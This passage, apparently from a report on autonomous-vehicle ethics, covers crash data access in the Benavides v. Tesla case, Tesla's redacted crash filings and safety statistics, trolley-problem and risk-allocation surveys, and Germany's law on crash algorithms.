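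The recorder may not even save data when a car hits a pedestrian. The American rules require it to do so if an airbag inflates or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. By the Munich team's formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h changes speed by only

80 / (80 + 1,500) × 50 ≈ 2.5 km/h

Level 3 cars approved under UN Regulation 157 need a second recorder, which Level 2 cars don't. It logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These entries can show whether the driver or the system was in control, which matters for liability, but they don't explain why the car did what it did.

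The most detailed records are the ones makers collect for themselves. After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the car was detecting, processing and commanding.

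| Record | What it stores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brakes in the seconds before a crash | What the software detected and planned |
| Level 3 recorder | When the system was driving and when it asked for a takeover | The reasons for its actions |
| Tesla's snapshot | What the system detected and commanded | How the maker or its training process set the trade-offs |

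A 2015 US law makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order, though federal safety investigators have their own access. In the EU, authorities may use the recorder's data only for accident research and analysis. Neither rule gives an injured pedestrian a direct right to the carmaker's own data.

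### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows how hard it can be to get such data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

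The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) reports data from the car showing that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes, although both functions could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, with a visual alert and no stated cause.

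The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. Letting drivers override the brakes allows them to cancel phantom braking, but it also allows a distracted driver to cancel a necessary stop.

Tesla also had a detailed record of McGee's driving. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by stopping, shifting into park and then shifting back into drive. On the day of the crash, it had already locked him out once. Tesla's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the company let drivers use it on roads like this one.

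Benavides's family sued in 2021 and asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla handed over front-camera video and some logs, but said it could not find a snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

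FlowingData (2025) quotes the Washington Post's account of the data recovery. A hacker known as greentheonly opened a copy of the computer's contents in a Starbucks near Miami airport and within minutes found the key data, which had been marked for deletion.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against the company without a trial. Tesla admitted that it had the data all along but called the failure an honest mistake. In April 2025 Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had withheld or tried to destroy the data on purpose. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. The delay had not damaged their case, because they had the data three months before the trial.

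The plaintiffs said the logs would prove that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (about 107 metres) away. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, so the Tesla could have stopped in time if it had started braking within about 1.9 seconds of detecting the Tahoe. If the plaintiffs were right, the car's sensors detected the Tahoe early enough, and the outcome depended on how the software treated an object beyond the end of the road.

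In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

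Tesla first asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, as reported in Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

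In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade groups argue against the verdict. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored McGee with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups respond that these features were not standard in 2019, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake unnecessarily more often, which could cause rear-end collisions.

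The point about needless braking is valid, but it doesn't explain why the car gave no audible warning. A needless chime does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the car should chime on much weaker evidence. The case against Tesla is weaker on causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

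The plaintiffs needed to show only what the car had detected and that it had not reacted, so they could win without knowing Tesla's braking threshold. Getting the data still took them more than three years of litigation, the car's own computers and a skilled hacker.

### Redacted crash reports

Most crashes never lead to a trial, so people who want to know whether software was involved often depend on federal records. Under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, carmakers must report certain crashes, including fatal ones, if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three entries as confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was within the system's operating conditions, and the written account of what happened.

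Tesla uses this option routinely. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal state that no other company does so (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They ask why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. This is an exaggeration because some entries remain public, but Tesla redacts the entries that would help most in explaining a crash.

In September 2026, Lambert began matching news reports of fatal crashes to these filings (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, 2026). One match was a crash on 22 August on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey. A Tesla crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into oncoming traffic, killing Phillip Eastman, a 68-year-old school board member. Police said the driver had lost control, and none of the news coverage mentioned driver assistance. In October, Lambert found that Tesla's filing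 marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

Popa describes two other fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes, and Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases from the same investigation. The headline names both systems, probably because readers cannot tell which one was on when Tesla withholds the version.

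A driving system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. At Vineland, the system may have steered the car off the road, or the driver may have overridden it, as the fuller record showed in the Texas crash that Law360 covered. Because the written account is redacted, Eastman's family cannot tell from the public filing which of these happened in the crash that killed him.

### The case for confidentiality

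Makers have reasons to keep some of this information private. The Washington Post sued for the redacted entries, and Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use them to compare how well each version of its hardware and software worked. Developing these systems costs billions, and a company may invest less if competitors can study its progress for free. A detailed account of a crash can also identify the people in it.

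Publishing the software itself carries other risks. Attackers could search the code for weaknesses, and someone who knew exactly when a car would brake could exploit that, for example by forcing it to stop. A maker that knew the exact test for publication might tune its cars to pass it. A single published weight could also mislead the public, because its effect depends on the rest of the planner.

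These arguments are strongest for source code and training data, and much weaker for an account of one crash, which shows what a car did but not how to build it. If the senators are right that other companies don't routinely redact such accounts, publishing them can't be ruinous. NHTSA could remove names and exact addresses and release the rest. According to its website, its chief counsel decides whether a confidentiality claim is valid, so the agency seems able to reject one.

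Makers could also publish measurements of behaviour, such as how often their cars pass cyclists at each distance. A rival can already measure this by buying a car, so the maker would lose little.

### Asking for an explanation

An owner in the EU can ask a carmaker for a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. This may include records of trips and inattention, if the company holds them and can link them to the owner. The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that a company must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right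 to an explanation.

A cyclist probably can't demand a similar explanation of why a car passed too close. The right covers decisions that a computer makes from someone's personal data, without human involvement, and that affect that person legally or in a similarly significant way. Driving software usually doesn't identify the cyclist, and at Level 2 a human is supervising. No court appears to have ruled on this. An owner whose car locks them out of driver assistance for inattention might have a better claim, because that decision is about an identifiable person.

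The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to owners. It entitles the user of a connected product to the data the product generates, if the maker can readily obtain it. This covers raw and lightly processed readings, such as speed, but not information the maker infers through further analysis, so it probably excludes the scores a planner gives to trajectories. A maker can also insist on confidentiality measures for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them. A cyclist hit by the car is not its user, so the Act gives them no right to the data.

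The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars to the existing vehicle-approval rules, but it requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules. The Act has its own right to an explanation, but only for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

The UK government considered making explainability one of the safety principles for self-driving cars but left it out of the draft it published in June 2026. It wrote that explainability and cyber resilience were "best dealt with elsewhere". It named the document that sets out its approach to cyber security but no equivalent for explainability.

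The draft contains no principle on transparency, although some respondents to an earlier consultation had listed "transparent and risk-based decision taking" among the behaviours they expected of self-driving cars. A reasonable argument for the omission is that officials will use the principles to decide whether a car can drive safely before it goes on the road, and they can test that without an explanation. The Automated Vehicles Act also provides for independent investigations after incidents. But a British cyclist will have no clear right to learn why a self-driving car passed so close, unless another part of the rules provides one. The principles don't cover Level 2 cars.

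Even where people have a right to an explanation, the maker can only explain what it knows. With a learned system, the reason given may not be what determined the car's path.

### What crash statistics can show

People who cannot inspect the software can still count crashes. Waymo publishes the distance its driverless taxis have covered and compares their crash rates with those of human drivers. The British consultation cites the company's results for 56.7 million miles up to January 2025:

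| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any crash with a serious injury | 85% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% |

These results are impressive and peer-reviewed, but Waymo conducted the research. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, so the results cover less than a third of its driving. A separate study, also using Waymo's data, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. The British government notes that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for others.

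The breakdown by road user matters because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Suppose that a new system changed the number of injuries in a city as follows:

| | Human drivers | Software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 24 | −70% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

A maker could truthfully advertise half as many injuries even if cyclists were worse off. Waymo's figures show that cyclists and pedestrians, as groups, were not worse off in the cities it served. They don't show whether children, or people walking at night, benefited as much as everyone else.

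Waymo's figures also don't show how its software trades one person's risk against another's. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% for cyclists and 92% for pedestrians. The planner may leave cyclists too little room, but the difference could have other causes, such as passengers opening doors into cyclists. A fleet can also reduce everyone's risk and still leave cyclists with a larger share of the remaining risk than they would bear under a different setting.

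Tesla's statistics are harder to interpret. The senators' letter draws on a May 2026 Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy. Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using "Full Self-Driving" "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk had shown a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. According to the letter, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with a federal count of crashes that ended with a vehicle being towed. The federal count includes many milder crashes. If all cars had three tow-away crashes for every airbag crash, a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would look three times as safe.

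Tesla also compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which on average are older and have fewer safety features. It counted a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, compared with 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. The five-second limit excludes a crash that happens eight seconds after the driver takes over during a dangerous manoeuvre, but the 30-second limit includes some crashes that the driver caused alone, so neither is clearly right. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to the car's communication systems can prevent it from learning of some events.

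The letter comes from senators who want stricter rules, but the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes does not depend on their views. Tesla could have used a federal count of airbag crashes instead. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly because NHTSA's order doesn't require makers to report how many cars use a system or how far they drive. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. The senators want the agency to also collect mileage, road types and incidents without a crash. Former Tesla video labellers told Reuters they had seen cars nearly hit children, and near misses like these don't appear in the federal crash data.

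Even perfect crash statistics for a Level 2 system would measure the software and its driver together. If drivers always steer away when the car gets too close to a cyclist, the crash rate stays low and doesn't show that the software drives too close. Records of when and why drivers intervene would reveal more about the software, but the makers hold them.

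## Unavoidable-crash dilemmas and public preferences

To learn how people want cars to divide danger, researchers have mostly used the unavoidable-crash dilemma, an imagined case in which every available action harms someone and the car must in effect choose whom. Some newer surveys ask how a car should spread small risks in ordinary traffic, and the answers look rather different from answers to the dilemmas.

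### From the tram to the car

The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original trolley problem in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it that name. In Foot's case, the driver of a runaway tram can either stay on course and kill five workers or steer onto another track and kill one. Foot compared this with a judge who could calm a murderous mob by having an innocent person executed. In both cases one person would die to save five, yet steering the tram seems far more acceptable, and Foot wanted to know why.

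In surveys, about 90 percent of people choose to kill one person to save five, but they may act differently under pressure. In 2017 a team led by the YouTuber Michael Stevens left seven people alone, one at a time, in what they believed was a railway control room, watching what looked like live footage of a train approaching five workers. Five of the seven never pulled the lever to divert the train towards a single worker. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason to be careful with survey answers.

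The tram dilemma applies easily to a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. The car version adds a passenger, who may have paid for the vehicle.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of about 1,900 Americans. The surveys described a car that is about to hit pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its own passenger. The researchers recruited participants for 25 cents each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so the sample does not necessarily represent the country.

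| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| How likely are you to buy a car that always protects its passengers? | Median of 50 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy one that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | Median of 19 |
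| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government does not regulate such choices? | Median of 59 |
| And if the government requires cars to minimise deaths? | Median of 21 |

People approved of the sacrifice less strongly when they imagined themselves and a relative in the car, but they still approved. They did not, however, want to buy such a car. In another of the surveys, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars, and 33 as a choice for a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like others to drive the self-sacrificing car.

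A law could force everybody to accept the same rule, but on average participants opposed one. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and making them sacrifice passengers would prevent ten more a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 1,000 years to make up for the 10,000 deaths the cars would have prevented.

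The gap between approving and buying is large, but it comes from people imagining a product that nobody sold. The question also made a very unlikely death central to the purchase, whereas real buyers compare prices and range, and brochures don't mention whom the car would sacrifice. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), a later German study, found a "surprisingly high" willingness among participants to sacrifice themselves when they were deciding what to do in a given situation rather than what to buy.

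At least one carmaker's employee has said publicly whom a car should save. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz: "Save the one in the car." He reasoned that if one person can certainly be saved, the car should at least save that one. This would favour the occupant over a cyclist, because the car has more information about the occupant and the cyclist is harder to predict.

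### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then came up with the idea for the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Each session presented 13 crashes in which a self-driving car could carry on or swerve. Drawings showed who would die with each outcome, and the visitor clicked on the one they preferred. The characters included babies in prams, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

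Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. They had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to Krügel's dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024). The scenes varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer people
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or overweight
- high or low social status
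- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between how often visitors spared one kind of character and how often they spared the other, averaged over the scenes' other features. If visitors spared the younger group in 70 percent of the scenes that set young against old, and the older group in 30 percent, the preference for the young would be 40 percentage points. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

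The team also grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters: a Western one, mainly North America and Europe; an Eastern one, mainly East Asian and Islamic countries; and a Southern one, mainly Latin America and the French overseas territories. The clusters differed mostly in how strong each preference was. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the East and stronger in the South, while Southern visitors had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People in poorer countries were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with high economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status people.

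Awad and colleagues described the three strongest preferences as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", but acknowledged that policymakers might reject them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* objects that the same three are not the strongest everywhere. In the Eastern cluster, sparing people who obeyed the law mattered more than sparing the young. In the Southern cluster, sparing people of high status mattered almost as much as sparing the young, a preference that hardly anybody would want to program into a car.

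The visitors were volunteers who could play as often as they liked. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents. After the researchers dropped everyone who had skipped a dilemma or answered more than once, 51,122 remained. That sample is still very large, but volunteers may not be representative of the public.

The main results do not seem to be specific to the website, though. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reports a laboratory experiment in which 34 people showed the same preferences for more lives over fewer, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. The experiment used the same kind of dilemma, so it can't resolve objections to the dilemma itself.

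### Forced choices and visible traits

The Moral Machine did not give respondents the option of treating everyone alike. *How does the method change what we measure?* describes a series of forced choices between two options as the typical method in this field. Such choices can make people appear to want unequal treatment when they don't. Suppose that 80 of 100 people want the car to ignore age, and the other 20 want it to save the young. Because they have to pick, 60 of the 80 spare the younger group and 20 spare the older. The website then records 80 votes for the young and 20 for the old, although most of the group wanted the car to ignore age.

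Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when a survey included the option to treat lives equally, most people wanted the car to do so for groups that differed in traits such as sex or social status. A defender of forced choices can answer that indifferent people should click at random, which would produce an average preference of zero. A strong preference therefore reveals something about how people break a tie, but it doesn't show that they want engineers to program cars to break ties that way.

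The drawings also gave visitors information that no car has. Cameras cannot distinguish an executive from a criminal, and some legal rules would forbid a car to use such traits anyway. Age is easier to see, but research detectors miss children more often than adults, especially at night, so a car programmed to protect the young first would sometimes fail to detect a child.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* quotes the Moral Machine team's admission that the scenarios assumed "100% certainty" in recognising the characters. The scenarios also assumed certainty about who would live and die. Certainty about death affects people's answers. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked participants in four experiments to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose to save the pedestrians, but their choices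 shifted with the risk of injury.

### Whether such crashes happen

Many engineers consider unavoidable-crash dilemmas a distraction. Andrew Chatham, who worked on self-driving cars at Google's parent company, said in 2016 that the cars had never had to choose between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*. He thought a car facing that choice had already made a mistake. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports that David Twohig, an engineer formerly of Waymo, called the dilemma a myth in August 2026, arguing that a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the crash.

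Twohig's claim is too strong. As Mobileye's engineers concede, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it. Careful driving makes unavoidable crashes rarer, which is much more valuable than choosing well among victims, but some will still happen because other drivers are careless.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a better argument, that a trolley-like crash requires the car to have too little control to avoid hitting anyone but enough to choose whom it hits. Krügel summarises this by saying that if the car can still make a controlled swerve, the crash was probably avoidable. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the necessary combination of circumstances "vanishingly unlikely" and notes that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. It contrasts them with the roughly 40,200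 deaths on American roads in 2016, many from ordinary causes such as alcohol and texting.

Davnall, another philosopher, argues from the physics of tyres that emergency braking is always the best response. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for steering is unavailable for braking. If a car travelling at 72 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. If it instead uses all its grip to move two metres sideways, it travels 14 metres forward before it is clear of the pedestrian. If someone else is standing level with the pedestrian in the car's new path, the car hits that person at about 63 km/h, even if it brakes as hard as it can over the last six metres. Braking is therefore better when there is one person in each path, and perhaps even when there are several people ahead and one to the side, because the slower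 impact is much less likely to kill.

This settles many of the crashes in the drawings, though "always" is an exaggeration. At high speed, a car needs less distance to steer around something than to stop. If the next lane holds a wall or a lorry instead of a pedestrian, swerving moves the danger to the passenger, and the harms have to be compared again.

Rarity is a weaker objection than it seems, because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. If software did all the driving, a dilemma that arose once in a billion miles would happen about 3,000 times a year. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million miles would probably not contain a single case, and Chatham was speaking after only a few million. Nobody knows the true rate. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the software must contain some rule for such a dilemma even if one never arises, though the rule may be simply to brake.

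Trust also matters, and Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, cite evidence that the public remains particularly concerned about the ethics of collisions. They interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars, and varied the details of two trolley-like cases to find out what would change the experts' minds. The experts could evidently reason about such cases, but that alone does not make the cases useful for design.

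### Principles for ordinary driving

The philosophers Patrick Lin and Geoff Keeling argue that dilemma cases could be worth studying even if no car ever faces a true dilemma, provided the cases isolate a principle that cars must apply every day. Laboratory experiments are also artificial, because the experimenter removes everything except the factor under test. Similarly, a case with two certain outcomes can show whether the number of victims matters, without complications such as a wet road or a hesitant cyclist.

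Rahwan made a similar point about cars in 2017. The World Economic Forum quotes him as saying that the question is not about a specific accident but about "the overall principle that an algorithm has to use to decide relative risk". For example, over ten million passes on a two-lane road, passing close to cyclists might injure eight cyclists and one car occupant, while passing wider might injure four cyclists and three occupants. Whoever sets the passing distance chooses between those two totals, even though no individual pass involves choosing a victim. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later called this kind of choice a statistical trolley problem.

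Google's patents show that engineers have thought about this. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe a 2014 patent on where a car should drive within its lane. The car might move away from a truck for its own safety, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side. It might also keep more distance from vulnerable road users. A patent describes what a company could build, not what its cars do, but this one involves a moral choice that doesn't depend on a crash being unavoidable.

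Critics doubt that the principles still hold when outcomes are uncertain. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that judgements about known outcomes differ in kind from judgements about risks. Noah Goodall, an engineer, would replace trolley problems with risk management, which deals with small shifts of danger among road users. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that a car makes a long sequence of decisions, each at "the intersection of multiple overlapping probability distributions". In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes calls the premise of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed". According to Gerdes, manufacturers would say they program cars to be safe.

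Bonnefon and colleagues raised a case that their surveys left out, in which a car can avoid a motorcycle by steering into a wall. The car's passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car. An engineer who wants the car to be safe still has to decide how much extra danger the passenger should accept for the rider's sake. Lin and Keeling seem right that thinking about simple cases can help with this decision, and Goodall seems right that the answer has to be about probabilities. Experiments are needed to test whether people's judgements change under risk.

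### Adding risk to the trolley problem

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested this in 2022 with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged a single case. In the standard trolley problem, 92 percent would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping, 91 percent still would. Support for the sacrifice fell gradually as the chance of escape rose to 20, 50 and 80 percent. At 80 percent, 49 percent of participants still wanted to divert the trolley.

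One might expect an even split at that point. Five people with a 20 percent chance of dying make one expected death (5 × 0.2), the same as the certain death of the single person, so someone who counted only expected deaths would be indifferent. But if all participants had reasoned this way, they would all have preferred the sacrifice until the numbers were equal, and the decline was instead gradual. Many must have also cared about something else, such as the difference between a certain death and a possible one.

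In a third experiment, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was 1 percent, and the chance of hitting the five ranged from 0.2 to 1 percent. Krügel reports almost the same answers as for the trolley. When the two chances were equal, 90 percent of participants put the single worker at risk.

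These results count against Nyholm and Smids's claim that risk changes moral judgement in kind, but they do not refute it, since the participants knew every probability exactly and a collision still meant death. *Morality on the road*, a study of everyday traffic situations, mentions an earlier experiment in which the driver's character, the act and its consequences affected people's judgements differently when the stakes were low. Cutting in front of another driver at a junction may be a different kind of wrong from endangering five workers.

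People also care about what a car does after a crash. Krügel and Uhl, with Bryn Balcombe, gave 1,138 Americans a choice between two risky manoeuvres. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after one manoeuvre but not after the other. This difference changed what participants thought the car should do, although the steps taken after the crash could not change who died. Participants were also willing to pay for technology that takes these steps. Their concern is reasonable, because the crash recorders in ordinary cars may not register a collision with a pedestrian.

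### Where people want the car to drive

Krügel and Uhl then dropped the dilemma. In December 2021 they showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other vehicles. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and dragged the car left or right across 99 possible positions. The chance of a collision was very small, and smallest in the middle. Moving towards one vehicle made a crash with that vehicle more likely. Any crash would kill everyone involved.

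People left the car in the middle when each of the other cars had one occupant. Otherwise they moved it, on average, towards the car with fewer people, though they would have left it in the middle if they only wanted to avoid collisions. Changing the occupants from one on each side to five on one side and one on the other shifted the average position by about nine steps out of 99.

The direction makes sense if people want to minimise expected deaths. Let n be the number of people in the fuller car, m the number in the emptier one, and d the distance the self-driving car moves from the middle towards the emptier one. If the chance of a collision on each side falls exponentially with distance, at a rate k, expected deaths are proportional to

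n × e^(−k × d) + m × e^(k × d)

which is lowest at

d = ln(n / m) / (2 × k)

With equal numbers, d is zero. With five people against one, the car should move over, even though this slightly raises the chance of some collision.

Some participants had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car. A selfish passenger would keep the car in the middle, where the danger to it is smallest. These participants moved it almost as far as the others did, between six and seven steps compared with nine, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even a completely impartial passenger would move it a little less, because counting their own death in both possible crashes lowers the ratio of deaths from five to one to six to two.

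In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92 percent correctly answered that the middle was the safest place for the car, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death. They compare this to entering a burning building to save a child, which people are more willing to do if they might survive. This is plausible, but the two sets of surveys also used different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, and nobody in their German survey had to choose between a car that moved over and one that stayed in the middle. Bonnefon's participants, too, approved of the sacrifice when asked what was moral, and gave selfish answers only when asked what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating their experiment with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

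### Eight countries

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident against its probability instead of making accidents as unlikely as possible. Preferences hardly differed between countries, and the social dilemma that Bonnefon's team had found disappeared in all of them. Krügel and Uhl think a global consensus should be easier to reach on risk than on crashes.

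| | Dilemma surveys | Risk surveys |
|---|---|---|
| What participants decide | Who dies in a certain crash | How to divide a small risk |
| Effect of sitting in the car | Much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them | Little or none on where the car should drive |
| Differences between countries | Three clusters that rank some traits differently | Small |

The striking contrast with the Moral Machine may come partly from the choice of questions. The Moral Machine's country clusters differed most visibly on age, status, pets and obedience to the law, but they all favored saving more people. A survey that varies the number of people and the type of vehicle therefore covers a subject on which people around the world already largely agreed. This limit may not matter to engineers, since a car can't detect status and rarely has to choose between a person and a pet.

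Participants in the German survey gave a lone cyclist only slightly more room than a lone car occupant, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across the eight countries, participants gave cyclists no extra consideration beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify. When the car on the other side was full of people, German participants moved the self-driving car closer to the cyclist, just as they did with a lone driver. In the Munich planner's terms, they gave up some equality to reduce the total risk.

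This does not justify designing cars to pass cyclists closely. The German survey stipulated that a collision would kill everyone, so five people in a car counted as five deaths. On a real road, a light collision might only dent the car but kill the cyclist. Someone who weighs severity as the participants did would have a reason to give the cyclist more room, even with a full car on the other side.

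## What the law requires of these trade-offs

Lawmakers, like the researchers who ran the surveys, started with the unavoidable-crash dilemma and only later turned to the small risks of ordinary traffic. Most of their rules apply to automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and few apply to driver assistance, although far more people use it.

### Germany's ban on weighing personal traits

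In 2016 the German transport ministry set up an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. For crashes that a car cannot avoid, it decided that:

- the software must protect people before animals and property
- it must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition
- it must not offset victims against one another
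- people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't

The ban on offsetting victims fits German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

The commission nevertheless allowed makers to program cars so that they generally cause fewer injuries. If a maker widens the gap to cyclists across its fleet, fewer people will probably get hurt, and nobody knows in advance who will be spared. By contrast, a car that swerves into a bystander to save two pedestrians sacrifices a particular person. The commission could not fully agree on cases in between, where several people are already in danger and the car can only reduce the number it hits.

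In 2021 the German parliament made part of this binding in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid all harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

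Section 1e omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the section doesn't clearly stop a car from steering towards one person instead of three. The constitution might forbid this, but no court appears to have ruled on it. A car that spared the young, as most Moral Machine visitors preferred, would be illegal because age is a personal characteristic.

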